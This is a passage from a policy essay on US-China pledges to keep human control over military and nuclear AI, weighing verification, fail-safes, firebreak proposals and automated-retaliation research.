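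At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI is "always under human control", while Trump was arguing for development without limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's remark was about AI in general. Two days later, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The channel is a practical step, but it is for talking after something has gone wrong and does not restrict what either military may automate.

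The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major military actions", and then as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule about any military decision would affect routine targeting, while a rule about major operations would not. Being "involved" is also weaker than being in control, and he did not mention nuclear weapons in any of the three versions.

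These details come from Bessent's interview, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out. The table sets his account beside the earlier commitments:

| Occasion | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries from the two governments |
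| White paper, November 2025 | Human control over all relevant weapons systems | Chinese policy document |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and faster work on crisis communications | Announcements by both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account in an interview |

The Shenzhen meeting is further evidence against the chip explanation. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi still called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

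Zhao's 2023 point about competition over rules has held up better. China held back when Washington was promoting norms for military AI. Now that Trump opposes global regulation, Xi is the one calling for human control, which commits him to little while the wording stays general. A detailed written agreement on what Bessent described would be a harder test of Xi's position. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

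## Is a promise of human control enough?

In his 2024 article, Zhao argued that China was resisting specific limits on its military growth but might endorse broad principles. He thought such endorsements were still useful, because once China's leadership publicly backed a principle, its officials and policy experts could help work out specific rules. His example was human involvement in nuclear decisions. If Beijing endorsed it, the two countries could discuss what counts as adequate human oversight.

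He suggested that these talks cover safety protocols, fail-safe mechanisms, and realistic simulations for decision-makers. He did not go into detail, but other specialists' proposals give an idea of what each would involve.

Safety protocols are rules for testing and using a system. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends policy and technical criteria for deciding how and when to keep humans in the loop on all nuclear-related processes. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, proposes thorough testing standards and regular reviews. A warning centre, for example, might test a new program on sensor data from past false alarms before anyone relies on it, and again after every update.

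A fail-safe mechanism leaves a system in a harmless state when something breaks. An old example is the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Su and colleagues cite it as a case of past cooperation between nuclear-armed states. For AI, they suggest a shutdown mechanism like the one that large technology companies promised for their own models in 2024. But shutting down a warning program is safe only if the staff can still read the sensor data without it.

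Simulations would put leaders in a staged crisis with software that is sometimes wrong. War games can produce unwelcome surprises. In a series described in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), military officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. Many did, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups able to exploit the weakness launched a nuclear attack.

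Xi endorsed the principle in Lima in November 2024, so the first half of Zhao's forecast came true. Two years later, the governments have not begun sustained talks on how to apply it. One possible reason is that Beijing seems to have sidelined its nuclear policy experts, as Zhao says in the same article. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports his more recent observation that even senior people in China, inside and outside government, often do not know Beijing's nuclear strategy. Talks may not achieve much if the Chinese participants neither make the policy nor know what it is.

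Zhao would probably reply that this is a reason to hold them. He wants other countries to encourage debate inside China, and thinks exchanges with foreigners could give Chinese experts more influence at home. He also wants defence officials, and ideally military officers, to join the diplomats who usually attend. Even modest exchanges could correct factual errors. He writes that Chinese experts have wrongly believed since at least 2020 that the United States was putting conventional warheads on some of its intercontinental missiles, a mistake that may have encouraged China's reported interest in doing the same.

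### Errors that reach the leader

A person who makes the final decision can still be wrong about what is happening. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers automated launch a well-understood danger that is relatively easy to prohibit, though he does not expect formal international agreements against it soon. In a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, he worries more about AI outside the nuclear command network, in intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and office software.

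Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise a night's reports about a missile brigade. According to the reports, some vehicles left their base, but the model writes that the brigade has dispersed its missiles. A planner copies the line into a briefing on conventional forces, and someone else uses that briefing for a nuclear assessment. The president then bases a decision on the model's mistake, even though the command network contains no AI and a human was in control throughout.

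Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in other systems could influence a nuclear decision, with "red teams" trying to make those systems fail. He considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole network in a real crisis. When he wrote, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. By March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command was telling Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, without specifying which systems used them.

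Saltini and Pan (2024) go further in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. They argue that requiring a human in the loop gives "little more than an illusion of safety" unless someone also measures how likely the whole system is to fail. They take nuclear power regulation as their model. Early regulators prescribed particular safety features, but by 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states agree on a similar limit on the probability of an accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year.

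To check a system against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI reports an attack that is not happening once a year. The backup system fails to correct it 1 time in 100, the operators then fail to catch it 1 time in 100, and the leader then orders a launch 1 time in 100. The yearly risk is:

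1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

That is ten times the limit. If the operators have learned to trust the backup system, and so miss half of the errors it misses, the risk rises to 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000. This is 500 times the limit, although a human is in the loop in both cases.

The proposal's weakness is that nobody has good numbers to put in. The world has gone about 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch, but at the usual 95% confidence level that record is compatible with a constant yearly risk as high as 1 in 27, so it can't show whether a system meets a limit of 1 in 10 million. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and those are the failures that matter most here. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would expose how little a promise of human control guarantees.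 But a government could use a made-up figure to reassure people, just as it can use the promise. The event tree is more useful for finding safeguards that are likely to fail together than for estimating the risk.

None of this conflicts with Zhao's proposal, since he saw the principle as a way to start talks about adequate oversight. Some supporters of human control also want plenty of AI in the rest of the system. A former White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". The official expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning but would keep it out of the decision to use the weapons. On Shanahan's argument, that line is hard to draw, because better warning software also has more influence over the decision.

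### A treaty and firebreaks

Other critics want binding rules. In July 2026, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met near Rome for three days (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The meeting's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), proposes a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to conduct fail-safe reviews, give leaders more time to decide and move away from launch on warning.

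The declaration does not define "reckless", and no government is likely to describe its own system that way. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and spoke at the assembly, calls human control necessary but "clearly insufficient". He proposes "firebreaks", built-in barriers that stop a system from moving towards nuclear use without human approval. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. Planners would not use AI to select nuclear targets before or during a war. States would report regularly on the AI in their command systems to a standing group of government experts. In a September article, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball also proposed independent audits.

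The first firebreak would prevent an automatic launch, but it would not stop a false warning from reaching the leader, because a person would still pass it on. The ban on AI targeting would do more about the problem Shanahan describes, since it would remove one kind of machine-written advice. It would also be harder to get, because Strategic Command wants AI to speed up decisions, and planning is one of the slowest parts of its work.

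Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the promise for another reason. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these governments fear that it could legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons, and this concern contributed to the removal of the nuclear clause from the American declaration of 2023. The Rome text avoids this problem by also demanding that nuclear weapons be eliminated within an agreed time frame, but that demand makes nuclear-armed states even less likely to accept the whole document.

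Zhao attended the assembly (APLN, 2026) and spoke on 14 July on the panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, alongside Kimball, Jason Pruet of OpenAI, the physicist Andre Geim and others. There seems to be no public recording or account of what he said. According to the declaration, the participants adopted it, but it does not list them, and there is no public sign that Zhao signed it. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, mention signatures from over a dozen Nobel laureates, but Zhao is not a laureate. His attendance is therefore not evidence that he supports the treaty. In 2024 he advised against concentrating on arms control measures that Beijing was unlikely to adopt soon.

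### Automated retaliation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain why a government might want a machine to launch nuclear weapons. Most people in this debate assume that no government does. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can strike back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Fear of retaliation would not stop a computer. A leader who hands the decision to a machine is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so the other driver has to swerve.

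They tested the idea with a story set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, the warning is vague. In another, Putin threatens a nuclear strike but would decide himself whether to launch it. In the third, an AI will launch the strike automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. The participants were 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, and 117 members of the British parliament.

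In the first study, making the threat explicit had a clear effect, whether Putin or a machine was to carry it out. The share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing Putin's red line fell from 54% to 45%. People also put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the machine decided than when Putin did. But the automated version stated outright that a computer would make the final decision, and the researchers removed that sentence from the later studies to make the test harder. They describe the evidence for an effect of automation across all three studies as "somewhat inconsistent", but the opening summary of their 2026 article omits this caveat.

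Schwartz and Horowitz also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this to its enemies. The researchers warn states against building such systems, and they found drawbacks for the side making the threat. The public, though not the politicians, thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

Critics of the promise of human control tend to overlook the protection it offers against blackmail. An automated threat can frighten an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that wanted to use one for blackmail would have to announce that it was breaking its promise. The promise offers less protection against a defensive system such as the Soviet Perimeter, which could reassure its own side even if the enemy had never heard of it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United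 States needs an automated system to deter an attack.

Russia's tone has also changed. According to Su and colleagues, the commander of its missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical" because the technology still needed study. That reason could stop applying once the technology has been studied further. In a May 2026 report that Kimball quotes, Russia called the decisive role of human judgement "an immutable constant".

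### What outsiders can check

Saltini and Pan write that there is "no simple way to verify" a commitment to human control. The satellites used to count missile silos cannot read the code in a bunker. Even if inspectors entered the command centre, the program they examined might not be the one that runs in a crisis, and engineers could change it the next day. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether an officer thinks carefully before approving a warning or approves everything, because the officer presses the same button either way. A government also has good reason to refuse such a visit, since an inspector who learned how the system works might learn how to disable it.

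China and the United States may not mean the same system by "NC3." According to Su and colleagues, China uses the term mainly for the software of its command systems, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces.

The proposed measures differ a good deal in how much outsiders could confirm:

| Measure | What outsiders could check | What would stay hidden |
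|---|---|---|
| A person must give the launch order | Laws and published doctrine | Whether the system can launch without one |
| No connection between warning AI and launch controls | Almost nothing without an inspection | The wiring and any later changes |
| Disclosure of AI use in nuclear assessments | Whether a rule exists | Whether staff follow it |
| Fail-safe reviews | Whether a government announces one and publishes any findings | Most of the findings |
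| A freeze on strategic launchers | Most silos, submarines and bombers, by satellite | The number of warheads |

A measure can be worth taking even if rivals cannot verify it, because every nuclear-armed state benefits from preventing its own accidents. The United States began a fail-safe review in 2022, and Su and colleagues want any future reviews to cover failures of AI models. Governments can also set higher standards for the companies that supply their software.

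Outsiders can compare a state's published doctrine with its behaviour. India has said publicly which council can authorise nuclear use and which one advises it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that command systems containing AI will stay under human control and will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. Such policies would not prove anything about the software, but other governments could use them to ask more precise questions.

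Zhao took a similar approach to no first use, another promise that is hard to verify. He suggested that China and the United States discuss which signs would make any country's pledge credible. His examples included clear doctrine, keeping vulnerable quick-strike weapons away from conflict zones, and openness about domestic procedures for checking a leader's launch order against the pledge. He did not apply this approach to AI, but it would fit. Although outsiders cannot see whether a leader trusts the software too much, they can see some of what determines how long the leader has to question it, such as whether a country relies on missiles in silos and practises launching them on warning.

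Kimball proposes a freeze on strategic launchers partly because governments could monitor it from a distance. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 launchers, China has an estimated 550 including unfilled silos, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. A freeze would not restrict AI, but Kimball expects it to improve the conditions for talks that might lead to restrictions.

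### Linking AI to older disputes

Combining the two subjects could also make both harder to settle. At a nuclear treaty meeting in Geneva in July 2024, Lindsay Rand, a scholar at Stanford and Carnegie, heard widespread calls for more discussion of AI. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, Rand (2024) warns that a state might refuse to discuss AI in command systems until it received concessions on something else, such as cuts to the enemy weapons that threaten its forces. Russia had already refused arms control talks with the United States because of the war in Ukraine. Rand would prefer a separate forum with technical experts, starting with narrow topics such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification.

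*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. The centre thinks concern about AI could advance nuclear diplomacy when the usual channels have failed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and the main nuclear treaty conference ended in May without agreement. The centre also points out that standards and tests for commercial AI are already partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

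The Lima statement gives the hopeful view some support, because Biden and Xi agreed on AI while making no progress on the size of their arsenals. But it was a brief statement of principle, and Rand's warning is about what happens when negotiators reach the command systems themselves. Her alternative also has limits. She models it on the expert group on autonomous weapons, which she admits has failed to agree on definitions, and it would start with satellite images, postponing the questions Zhao wanted to discuss.

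China already links nuclear subjects in the way she fears. Zhao wrote in 2024 that Beijing insisted on addressing no first use and mutual vulnerability (American acceptance that China can always retaliate) before broader nuclear talks. He thought Washington would have to engage on both and suggested starting with general discussions that required neither side to change its policy.

These older disputes matter more in his work than AI does. In *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, which *Foreign Affairs* published on 30 April 2026, Zhao argues that each country fears the other will use nuclear weapons first and that both are mistaken. He writes that a no-first-use agreement would not be credible enough to remove this fear. He proposes more openness about short-range nuclear weapons, because they are the most relevant to a regional war and the most likely to make each side expect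 a first strike. This proposal does not depend on any agreement about AI.
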